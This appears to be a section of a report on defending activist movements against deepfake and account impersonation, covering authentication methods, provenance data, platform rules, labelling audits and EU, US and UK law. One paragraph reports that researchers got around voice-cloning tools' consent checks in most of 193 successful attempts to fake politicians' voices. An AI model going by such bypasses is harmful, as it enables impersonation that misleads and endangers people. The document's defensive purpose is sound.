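People seem to use this kind of check without training. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of friends to make sure they were really messaging each other before one sent a credit card number. Ten of the 12 pairs who hadn't been taught to compare encryption keys improvised, for example by making a video call or asking a question that only the friend could answer. Live face and voice cloning has made video calls less reliable. A question about shared experience still works if the answer isn't on social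 media and the opponent has no informer in the group.

An hour before a march, a leader cannot take thousands of calls. One contact in each branch could call the leader and pass on the answer, though members then have to trust the contact.

### Official channels and shared approval

A movement can also tell its members in advance where real instructions will appear. It might print on its leaflets that any change to a march will be posted on its website and in one named channel. Members would then treat a voice note in a group chat as a rumour until the same instruction appeared in those places. A post there shows that somebody with access to the account published it.

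This assumes that members remember the list and can reach the channels, which a government may block. It fails if somebody hijacks the account or if members mistake a lookalike for the real one. Small differences can reveal a fake. The German journalist Bastian Obermayer recognised a fraudulent message in 2026 by a misspelling in the sender's name, according to InternetUA's *Пов’язані з ФСБ хакери атакують акаунти європейських журналістів і політиків* (2026) ("FSB-linked hackers attack the accounts of European journalists and politicians").

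RaReNet and CiviCERT's *Digital First Aid Kit* is a free guide for activists facing online emergencies. Its page *Someone is Impersonating Me Online* recommends getting platforms to verify profiles, setting up alerts for the group's name and saving a copy of the genuine page as evidence. Registering the group's name early on new platforms also makes sense, because the Chinese operators whom OpenAI exposed said they had taken dissidents' names on Bluesky before the dissidents could.

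Requiring two people to approve any call to action protects against both a stolen account and a single dishonest officer. Suppose five officers can post to the official channel, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of their account during a campaign. If any one of them can issue an order alone, the chance that an opponent gains that power is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

If an order needs two officers, the opponent must take over at least two accounts, and the chance falls to

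$$1 - 0.95^5 - 5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.02.$$

The real improvement would be smaller, because one phishing campaign may fool several officers. Requiring a second approval also fails if the second officer approves every request.

Requiring two officers instead of one can delay a message. If each of the five officers has a 50% chance of being reachable on a given night, the chance of reaching at least one is 97%, but the chance of reaching at least two is 81%. A sensible compromise is to let any officer call off an action but require two to start or escalate one. An opponent could then cancel a march by stealing a single account, but a movement can recover more easily from a lost march than from a riot.

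### Signatures

A leader can sign statements digitally using software that creates two mathematically linked keys. The leader keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The software calculates a signature from the private key and the text of a statement, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the statement. Changing a single word of the statement makes the check fail.

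A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those words. An opponent can resend an old signed order, such as "Come to the square now", so the signed text needs to include a date. Members also need the correct public key, which the movement should publish well before a crisis. A valid signature can still come from someone who stole the private key or from a leader under duress.

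Few members will check signatures themselves, and a hurried voice note from a march probably won't have one. Signatures are more practical for daily bulletins and press statements, which one technically confident person in each branch can check. Some systems split the signing power among several people, so that signing a message requires the approval of, for example, any two of five.

### Safety numbers

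Encrypted messengers use keys too, but the app normally gets a contact's public key from the company's server. Someone who corrupted the server could substitute a different key and secretly read and change messages between two people. Someone who hijacked a phone number could register it again with a new key. *SOAP* (Linker and Basin, 2024) describes how attackers did this to several numbers, including a prominent journalist's, after breaking into Twilio, the company that sent Signal's registration codes.

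To guard against this, two people can compare the safety number the app calculates from both of their public keys. If it matches on both phones, no one between them is reading or altering their messages. They should compare it in person or through another trusted channel.

Studies suggest that few people check encryption keys successfully. In Vaziripour's experiment, pairs of participants used three messaging apps and were told to make sure that nobody else could read their messages. Pairs who had no lesson on keys found and completed the check in only 14% of attempts. Another 24 pairs learned why keys matter, though not where to find them in the apps, and succeeded 79% of the time. They succeeded 96% of the time with Viber, which started a phone call and guided them through the comparison. Finding and completing the check took 11 minutes on average.

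Even people who compare the numbers can miss a mismatch. Linker and Basin cite a study in which technically experienced users, told to compare safety numbers by message, missed 40% to 60% of the mismatches. People probably check less often in everyday use than any of these figures suggest, because experimenters tell participants to check. *Sounds Good?* (2024) summarises several studies as showing that people almost never check in practice.

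The paper also notes that apps built these checks for pairs of people. A group of 40 has 780 pairs, so checking them all would take about 100 hours at the 7.8 minutes that Vaziripour's participants needed just to complete a check. But a movement that mainly wants to authenticate one leader needs only 39 checks, which would take about five hours. Scanning codes at the door of a meeting should be much faster.

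Members can also protect one another. If one in ten checks the leader's safety number and half of those would notice a mismatch, each member has a 5% chance of catching a false key. The chance that at least one member notices is then about 86% if an attacker targets all 39 followers in the group at once, but only 5% if the attacker targets one person.

### Automatic checks and stolen accounts

Signal has tried to remove the human effort from checking keys. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, August 2026) describes a new check that replaces the meeting with a public record. Signal logs every change of key, and two outside companies, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, sign each version of the log so that Signal cannot show different histories to different users. A user's app regularly checks its own entry, and the user presses a button to check a contact's.

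The new check should help movements whose members would never compare long numbers, but it cannot show who is holding the phone. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that the check "does not prevent impersonation or account compromise". It also works only if the user has the contact's phone number, so activists who use Signal usernames to keep their numbers private have to compare safety numbers instead.

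Account theft is a serious problem for any method that relies on an account. In early 2026, attackers posing as "Signal Support" asked people for a code and PIN that would let them take over their accounts. Bernhard (2026) reports in *Signal Phishing Attack* that the targets included German politicians, officials and journalists. The attackers had written to almost 14,000 accounts by January, according to Reuter (2026) in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* ("Signal to warn more strongly about phishing").

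Activists were among the targets of a similar campaign that autumn. Citing *Le Monde*, Loupia's *Cyberattaques russes* ("Russian cyberattacks", 2026) reports that French supporters of Ukraine, journalists and a member of parliament received links from the hacked accounts of people they knew. *Le Monde* attributes the campaign to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. Some messages used the name of Pour l'Ukraine, a French campaign group, and invited people to a supposed Telegram group. Hock's *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* ("New phishing attacks on journalists and politicians via Signal", 2026) explains that victims who followed the steps would have added the attackers' device to their Telegram accounts, allowing the attackers to read and send messages.

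None of these reports describes a stolen account being used to call for a riot. But an order sent from a leader's real account would reach the right people and look authentic without any AI. Neither encryption nor the use of an official channel would stop it, but shared approval, or a call to someone who is with the leader, could. Users can also set a registration lock, a PIN that Signal and WhatsApp require before anyone can re-register a number. Linker and Basin write that the lock rules out most attacks through text messages, but that members cannot tell whether their leader has turned it on. The lock also fails if users give the PIN to fake support staff.

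### Provenance data

Provenance data authenticates a file rather than an account. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Under this standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. People still have to decide whether they trust the signer.

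A union could attach a digitally signed record to its videos so that journalists can tell them from imitations. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) recommends something similar to newsrooms in *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (2026). But screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing record is therefore not evidence of forgery. The method works much better for an original file that a union emails to a newspaper than for a clip that members forward between chats. Whether viewers see the record also depends on the platform.

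Records that survive may also be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone could replace the time stamp on a signed image without the checking software detecting the change. In another case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but one of Adobe's checking tools kept reporting the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

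Young and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, are more optimistic. They propose adding an invisible watermark from which software can recover a stripped record. But they accept that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence results without secure hardware. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. For now, a movement can use provenance data to support its account of a video but should have other evidence ready.

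### Protecting people who need anonymity

A provenance record can show who made a file, when, and where. If an activist films a police officer beating someone, that information makes the video more credible, but it could also lead the police to the activist. *Personhood credentials* (2024) notes that some websites remove such data by default to protect their users.

To protect privacy, C2PA's designers allowed some details, such as location, to sit outside the protected part of a file so that people could remove them later. Golaszewski and colleagues used this gap to insert a false location into a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and one of the checking tools did not detect it. They suggest handling such deletions with additional signatures instead. The standard also makes checking for revoked certificates optional, because an online query can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski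 and colleagues prefer downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which offer better privacy. Better design could reduce the conflict between privacy and security, at least in these two cases.

Authentication doesn't always require a legal name. An organiser can sign every statement with the same key under a pseudonym, which lets readers confirm that the author has not changed. A ring signature, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman proposed in 2001, proves that one member of a listed group signed a message without revealing which one. The list could still endanger the people on it if the police obtained it.

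Linker and Basin's SOAP protocol helps people confirm a contact's identity through accounts they already know. The contact logs in to, for example, Microsoft and GitLab, and each company signs a scrambled version of the safety number. An impersonator would have to break into those accounts as well. The companies learn that someone is using the messaging app but not whom they are talking to. SOAP existed only as two prototypes in 2024, and it doesn't suit people who want to hide those accounts from the person checking their identity.

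Shared approval can also make the approvers obvious targets for arrest, and it can turn a leaderless movement into one with a committee in charge. A leaderless movement could limit approval to a few risky decisions, rotate the approvers and leave everything else to local groups. Or it could hold a vote, as in June 2019, when thousands of Hong Kong protesters voted in a Telegram group on whether to go home or stay outside police headquarters.

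One operator can impersonate many voters in an online vote by running many accounts. Personhood credentials, a proposed way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are, might limit each person to one anonymous vote. But if the government issues the credentials, dissidents may have good reason not to ask for one. The credentials also can't keep out police officers, because they only prove that the holder is human.

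### Testing the methods on the Panther letters

If readers had insisted on digital signatures, they would have caught the letters that the FBI forged in the names of Connie Matthews and "Big Man" Howard. Agreed phrases might also have worked, unless the Bureau learned them from its wiretaps. Shared approval could have exposed the false party directive and the expulsion notice in David Hilliard's name. But none of these methods would have helped with a complaint from an invented student, because there was no real sender to check with. For such letters, the Panthers would have needed to make a habit of not acting on a stranger's accusations. Authentication also would not have settled the real quarrel between Newton and Cleaver.

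### The first hours after a suspected fake

RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026) counts at least 100 journalists in 27 countries whom deepfakes targeted between December 2023 and December 2025. They often found out from relatives, viewers or angry strangers. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)* (2026) advises them to warn the public, protect themselves, document the attack and report it. A movement has a more urgent task, which is to stop anyone from acting on the message. Combining RSF's advice with the methods above gives this sequence:

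1. Recipients hold off on what the message asks and send it to one named contact, not to the whole group. If it warns of immediate danger, they get to safety first and check afterwards.
2. The contact reaches the supposed sender by a known route. If that fails, two other officers decide what to do, and meanwhile the order does not stand.
3. The supposed sender looks for signs of a stolen account, such as an unfamiliar linked device. If there are any, the movement uses a different channel for its correction and warns members that someone may have read their private messages.
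4. Two officers approve a short notice and publish it on the official channels. It describes the fake without reposting it and gives the real plan. If they are not yet sure, they call the message "unconfirmed", because wrongly calling a genuine recording fake would make their next denial less believable. They don't guess in public at who made it.
5. Someone other than the target saves the original file and takes screenshots showing the account name, date, time and exact address. RSF also recommends web archives, which keep a copy if the post disappears, and a search of the platforms' advertising libraries, since a sponsored post involves a traceable payment.
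6. The same person reports the fake to the platform, using contacts that the movement collected beforehand, and alerts fact-checkers and allied groups.

RSF suggests that a target hand over their social media accounts to someone they trust, because watching a fake of oneself say humiliating things is a form of psychological abuse. This also lets someone else speak in the activist's name, so the activist should choose the person before an attack.

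This sequence is based on practical experience and reasoning, and nobody seems to have tested it in a trial. But a movement can rehearse it with a harmless message and time the first four steps. If those steps take three hours and the movement usually announces changes an hour before a march, a correction will come too late. The organisers could then appoint more contacts or stop making late changes.

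## What platforms and laws do about impersonation

Most large platforms ban impersonation, so a movement that reports a fake can usually cite a written rule. They also promise to label realistic AI media, but audits have found that they leave much of it unlabeled. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required companies to mark what their AI tools produce.

None of this would much help a union branch secretary, unknown outside the union, whose cloned voice tells members to attack a bus depot that night. Older laws against inciting crime usually fit such a case best.

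### The written rules

The table gives the main rules as the companies had published them in 2025.

| Platform | Posing as someone else | Realistic AI media |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Bans it if the aim is to deceive | Adds a label, and a more prominent one if the material could seriously mislead the public |
| YouTube | Bans channels and videos that pass as another person's | Uploaders must disclose it, and the person shown can ask for removal |
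| TikTok | Bans it, and parody accounts must identify themselves | Uploaders must label it, and may not imitate private adults without permission |
| X | Bans it, and parody accounts must say so at the start of their name | Bans deceptive media that is likely to cause harm |
| Telegram | Puts a "fake" label on some reported accounts | No general labelling rule |

Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X remove networks of fake accounts whose operators hide who they are. Telegram's terms prohibit promoting violence in publicly visible channels, so that rule doesn't cover a forged order in a private group.

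TikTok's written rules would help the branch secretary most, because they give private adults stricter protection than politicians. But reporting the message as incitement is probably quicker on any platform, because a moderator can then remove it without working out whose voice it is. A moderator who believes the recording is genuine, however, may also punish the secretary's real account.

By 2026 platforms were relying less on uploaders to disclose AI content and more on their own detection, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers. TikTok combines uploaders' labels with provenance data, invisible watermarks and detection models, and had labelled more than 3 billion items by July. That total does not show how many fakes went unlabelled. In the Canadian network, most of the fakes built on real influencers' footage had no label.

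### YouTube's search for faces

YouTube's likeness detection tool looks for AI-made copies of a person's face. The company first offered it to the roughly 4 million eligible members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos (MediaPost, *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*). In March 2026, it began a pilot for officials, political candidates and journalists (Axios, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). In April, it opened the tool to celebrities, including those without a channel (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026).

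Activists never had their own category in YouTube's AI face shield, but they can now enrol as ordinary users. PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* describes the feature's extension to all eligible adults. To enrol, an organiser has to own or manage a YouTube channel and live in a country where the feature is available.

To enrol, the organiser submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube says verification can take up to five days. Its software then builds a template of the face, scans each newly uploaded video once and lists possible matches, some of which may be genuine footage. The organiser reviews the list and can ask YouTube to remove a video. Staff then consider whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether it identifies the person, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness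 detection tool to more creators*. They also make exceptions for parody and satire.

The tool would not have found the Khan recording, because it searches only for faces. YouTube has said it is working on extending the tool to voices. Since the software checks only new uploads, it will presumably also miss a fake that appeared before the person enrolled. Anyone can still file a privacy complaint by hand, but YouTube has usually given the uploader 48 hours to respond, which is too slow for the branch secretary.

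Enrolling can also expose people who need anonymity. YouTube keeps the legal name and face template for up to three years after the person last signs in, unless they withdraw. If several people enrol through one channel, everyone authorised to manage the channel's matches can see each person's legal name next to their matches. An organiser who uses a pseudonym would have to trust all the colleagues with that access to keep their name private.

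### Missing labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested in October 2025 whether platforms kept their promise to label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

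The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved.

Whether an AI label appeared depended on the AI tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Labelling can therefore work when the tool marks its files and the platform reads the marks. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be attaching provenance data to content from its own meta.ai site.

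These were fairly easy tests, because the fakes came from companies that had promised to mark their output. Forgers can use software that adds no mark, and neither audit included audio-only recordings. Platforms therefore probably label malicious fakes less often.

A missing label says little about whether a video is real. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a video is fake, on a platform that labels a third of fakes and never labels genuine videos. If there is no label, the chance is still

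$$\frac{0.2 \times \frac{2}{3}}{0.2 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.8} \approx 0.14.$$

The new laws also require companies to help people identify what their tools have made. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on 243 tests covering 13 providers, which Indicator and WITNESS ran in August 2026. Seven providers seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every image made by its own company's tool.

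### Voice-cloning tools

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six voice-cloning tools by trying to generate false statements in the voices of eight politicians. It succeeded in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%, according to its report *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). Three tools required a specific spoken statement before cloning a voice, but researchers got around this in most attempts. Only ElevenLabs recognised and blocked the voices of American and British politicians, though it did not block those of major EU politicians.

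Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) examined safeguards against cloning anyone's voice and found that four of the six companies took no basic steps to prevent cloning without permission. It did not repeat CCDH's earlier count of political fakes, so comparing the two does not show whether the 80% figure has fallen. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the tools' 2026 versions.

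A list of blocked voices protects a president but not a branch secretary, whose voice will never be on it. A reliable check that the speaker has consented would protect both. Neither safeguard stops someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

### A Serbian crowd chants for Duterte

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that can overturn the company's content decisions, has ruled on a manipulated protest video. After former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested in March 2025, a Facebook user reshared an eight-second video of a crowd. *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) describes people carrying the Serbian flag while voices on the soundtrack chant "Duterte!" A caption placed the scene in the Netherlands, where Duterte was in custody. Somebody had changed the sound to make one movement's march seem like a rally for another cause.

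The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up, but said it should have had a "High-Risk" label. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Board also found that the video was almost identical to others that fact-checkers had already assessed. It asked Meta to explain publicly how it uses its labels and to give fact-checkers better tools.

AInauten's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that, in a separate case about war footage, the Board overturned Meta's decision not to label an AI video of damaged buildings in Haifa. The video had over 700,000 views.

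The Board can improve the rules that moderators apply to future fakes, but it acts far too slowly to help while a fake is spreading. It took up the Duterte case on 22 July, about four months after his arrest.

### The European duty to label

The EU's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI tools must also mark their output in a form software can read. Tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on 2 December, reports iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) ("AI Act brings new obligations from today"). Companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

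EU law now requires labels on some AI-made or altered content, though EBU Spotlight (2026) writes that it covers all of it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity, even if they post them on social media. A hired provocateur therefore has to label a deepfake that an angry amateur could post without a label. The duty also covers people outside the EU who make deepfakes for an audience inside it, though a fine is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

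The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks from their services, and lists prominent markings on deceptive media as one way to do so. These markings can cover any convincing fake, including one made without AI. The AI Act does not require platforms to label a deepfake merely because they host it.

The AI Act provides for fines but gives the branch secretary no right to have the recording removed. The secretary could instead report it under the Digital Services Act as illegal incitement. Platforms must deal with such reports in a "timely" manner, but the Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline.

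France has a law that fits impersonation more closely. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) explains that it is an offence there to circulate an AI imitation of someone's image or words without their consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or stated. The law protects unknown people as well as famous ones, but prosecution is too slow to stop a fake that spreads overnight.

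### Denmark's bill

Denmark plans to give everyone control over realistic imitations of their face and voice. Under the first draft, sharing an imitation would require the person's consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The government hoped the law would take effect in July 2026, but it did not introduce the bill until 8 October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

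B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) ("Culture minister wants to ban sharing AI copies of people") reports that Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes the law can take effect at the new year and make technology companies remove illegal deepfakes quickly. Somebody has turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent. In October the bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

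If parliament passes the bill, the branch secretary would have a good claim. The lack of consent would be enough to make the recording illegal, so the secretary would not have to prove that it damaged their reputation or was intended to cause violence. The platform would then have to act on a report under the Digital Services Act or risk a fine.

The protection would apply only in Denmark, however. When the plan was announced in 2025, the Danish culture ministry acknowledged that material removed in Denmark could remain visible from other countries. That would be a serious gap for an exile movement with members in several countries.

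### Narrow American laws

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law would help an activist targeted with sexual deepfakes, but it does not cover a cloned voice calling for a riot.

The NO FAKES Act, which YouTube supports, would give people a federal right to control digital copies of their face and voice. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI deepfakes spread, Denmark plans to give individual citizens copyright ownership*, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. Other proposals would help organisers less. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) compares several of them, including one requiring political advertisements to disclose AI-made audio and a privacy bill that explicitly excludes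 audio data.

States have tried to ban deceptive deepfakes about elections, but the courts have been sceptical. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two Californian laws. He found that one, which restricted deceptive election material, violated freedom of speech. He found that the other, which required large platforms to remove or label such material, conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. One of the plaintiffs, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Both laws were about public elections, so they would not have covered the fake video in the SAG-AFTRA contract vote.

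Older laws might help the branch secretary more. Since 2011 it has been a crime in California to impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and victims can sue. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the authorities can also punish a call to break the law if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. A message such as "Attack the depot tonight" could meet that test, but six months of posts from a synthetic persona suggesting that peaceful protest is pointless probably would not.

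An impersonator can be hard to convict even when easy to identify. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the January 2024 robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million that September for disguising where the calls came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

### Britain since the Khan recording

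The police found no offence in the fake Khan recording. Since 31 January 2024, however, the Online Safety Act has made it a crime to send a knowingly false message, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause its likely audience more than trivial psychological or physical harm. The maximum sentence is short because only magistrates' courts try the offence.

The new offence might still not have covered the Khan recording. Prosecutors would have had to identify who made or knowingly spread the fake and prove that this person meant to harm its audience, not just to mock the mayor. People who shared the recording because they thought it was real would not have committed the offence.

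A false order to attack a depot is an easier case because encouraging a crime was already illegal in Britain, whatever voice the speaker used. The police can also act quickly. In August 2024, during riots across England, a man went to prison for three months under the new law for pretending on a TikTok livestream to be running from a mob in Derby. But the police must first find the person responsible, and members may act on the message before the case reaches court. Platforms must remove illegal material swiftly once they know about it, so the secretary would again depend on a moderator.

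### Satire, hoaxes and dissent

A broad ban on deceptive imitations would also restrict a tactic that activists use themselves. In 2004 a member of the Yes Men, a group of political pranksters, appeared on BBC World as a Dow Chemical spokesman and announced that the company would pay $12 billion to victims of the Bhopal gas disaster in India. Because viewers believed him at first, Dow had to deny the announcement publicly, which drew attention to the fact that it was not going to pay.

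The European rules allow little of that sort of deception. Satirical deepfakes can carry a less intrusive label only if the satire is evident to the audience, and the Commission's guidelines exclude anything whose nature is unclear. A campaign organisation that made a convincing spoof of a chief executive would therefore have to disclose at once that it was a spoof, whereas a private individual could post the same video without a label.

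Denmark's earlier draft had a wider exception, which covered parody, social criticism and criticism of those in power, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill also leaves room for satire, according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026) ("Culture minister wants to ban sharing deepfakes"). But a moderator with a few hours to decide and a possible fine to consider will often find it safer to remove a post that may be satire than to defend it.

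Faster removal can sometimes harm movements. The Chinese operators who filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo would have benefited from a rule that made platforms remove posts before investigating. Strict identity checks on complainants would make such abuse harder, but they would also deter activists who cannot safely reveal their names.

Governments can also use rules against falsehood to suppress the truth. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces. That July a court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, to seven years in prison for criticising the war at a council meeting. A government with a broad deepfake law could similarly claim that a real video of police violence was fake and prosecute whoever posted it.

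A narrower offence would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only to someone who knowingly imitates a real person to cause violence, fraud or another serious crime. That would protect the branch secretary without criminalising the Yes Men. It would add fairly little to existing laws on incitement, but prosecutors would no longer have to fit a forged message into an offence written for real speakers.

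### When the state is the impersonator

These laws are weakest when the impersonator works for the government that enforces them. The AI Act's disclosure duties do not apply where another law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission gives the example of an "AI-undercover agent". The exemption can cover public authorities other than the police, and it extends to deepfakes of events that never happened.

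The exemption applies only if the authorising law specifies the purposes and circumstances of use and protects other people's rights, though the law need not name a particular AI system. Normal rules on evidence still apply. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man had not had a fair trial because undercover police had incited the offence. A protester whom a police persona talked into arson could use the same argument, but the leader whose voice the police had imitated could use it only if they were also on trial.

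British law goes further and since 2021 has allowed the police and several other public bodies to authorise undercover agents to commit crimes. Police in the United States already buy AI personas. None of the American laws described above would have required the White House to label its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

If a foreign government is responsible, the victim can hardly expect help from that government's courts and has to rely on the platform, which may be slow to respond. X was slow to respond when Citizen Lab reported the PRISONBREAK accounts.

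A lawsuit against one's own government can succeed, but it can take years. Kate Wilson, an environmental activist, had a relationship with Mark Kennedy without knowing that he was a police officer. She and other women began legal action in 2011. In 2021 a tribunal ruled that the police had violated her human rights, including her freedom of expression and assembly, and the following year it awarded her about £229,000.
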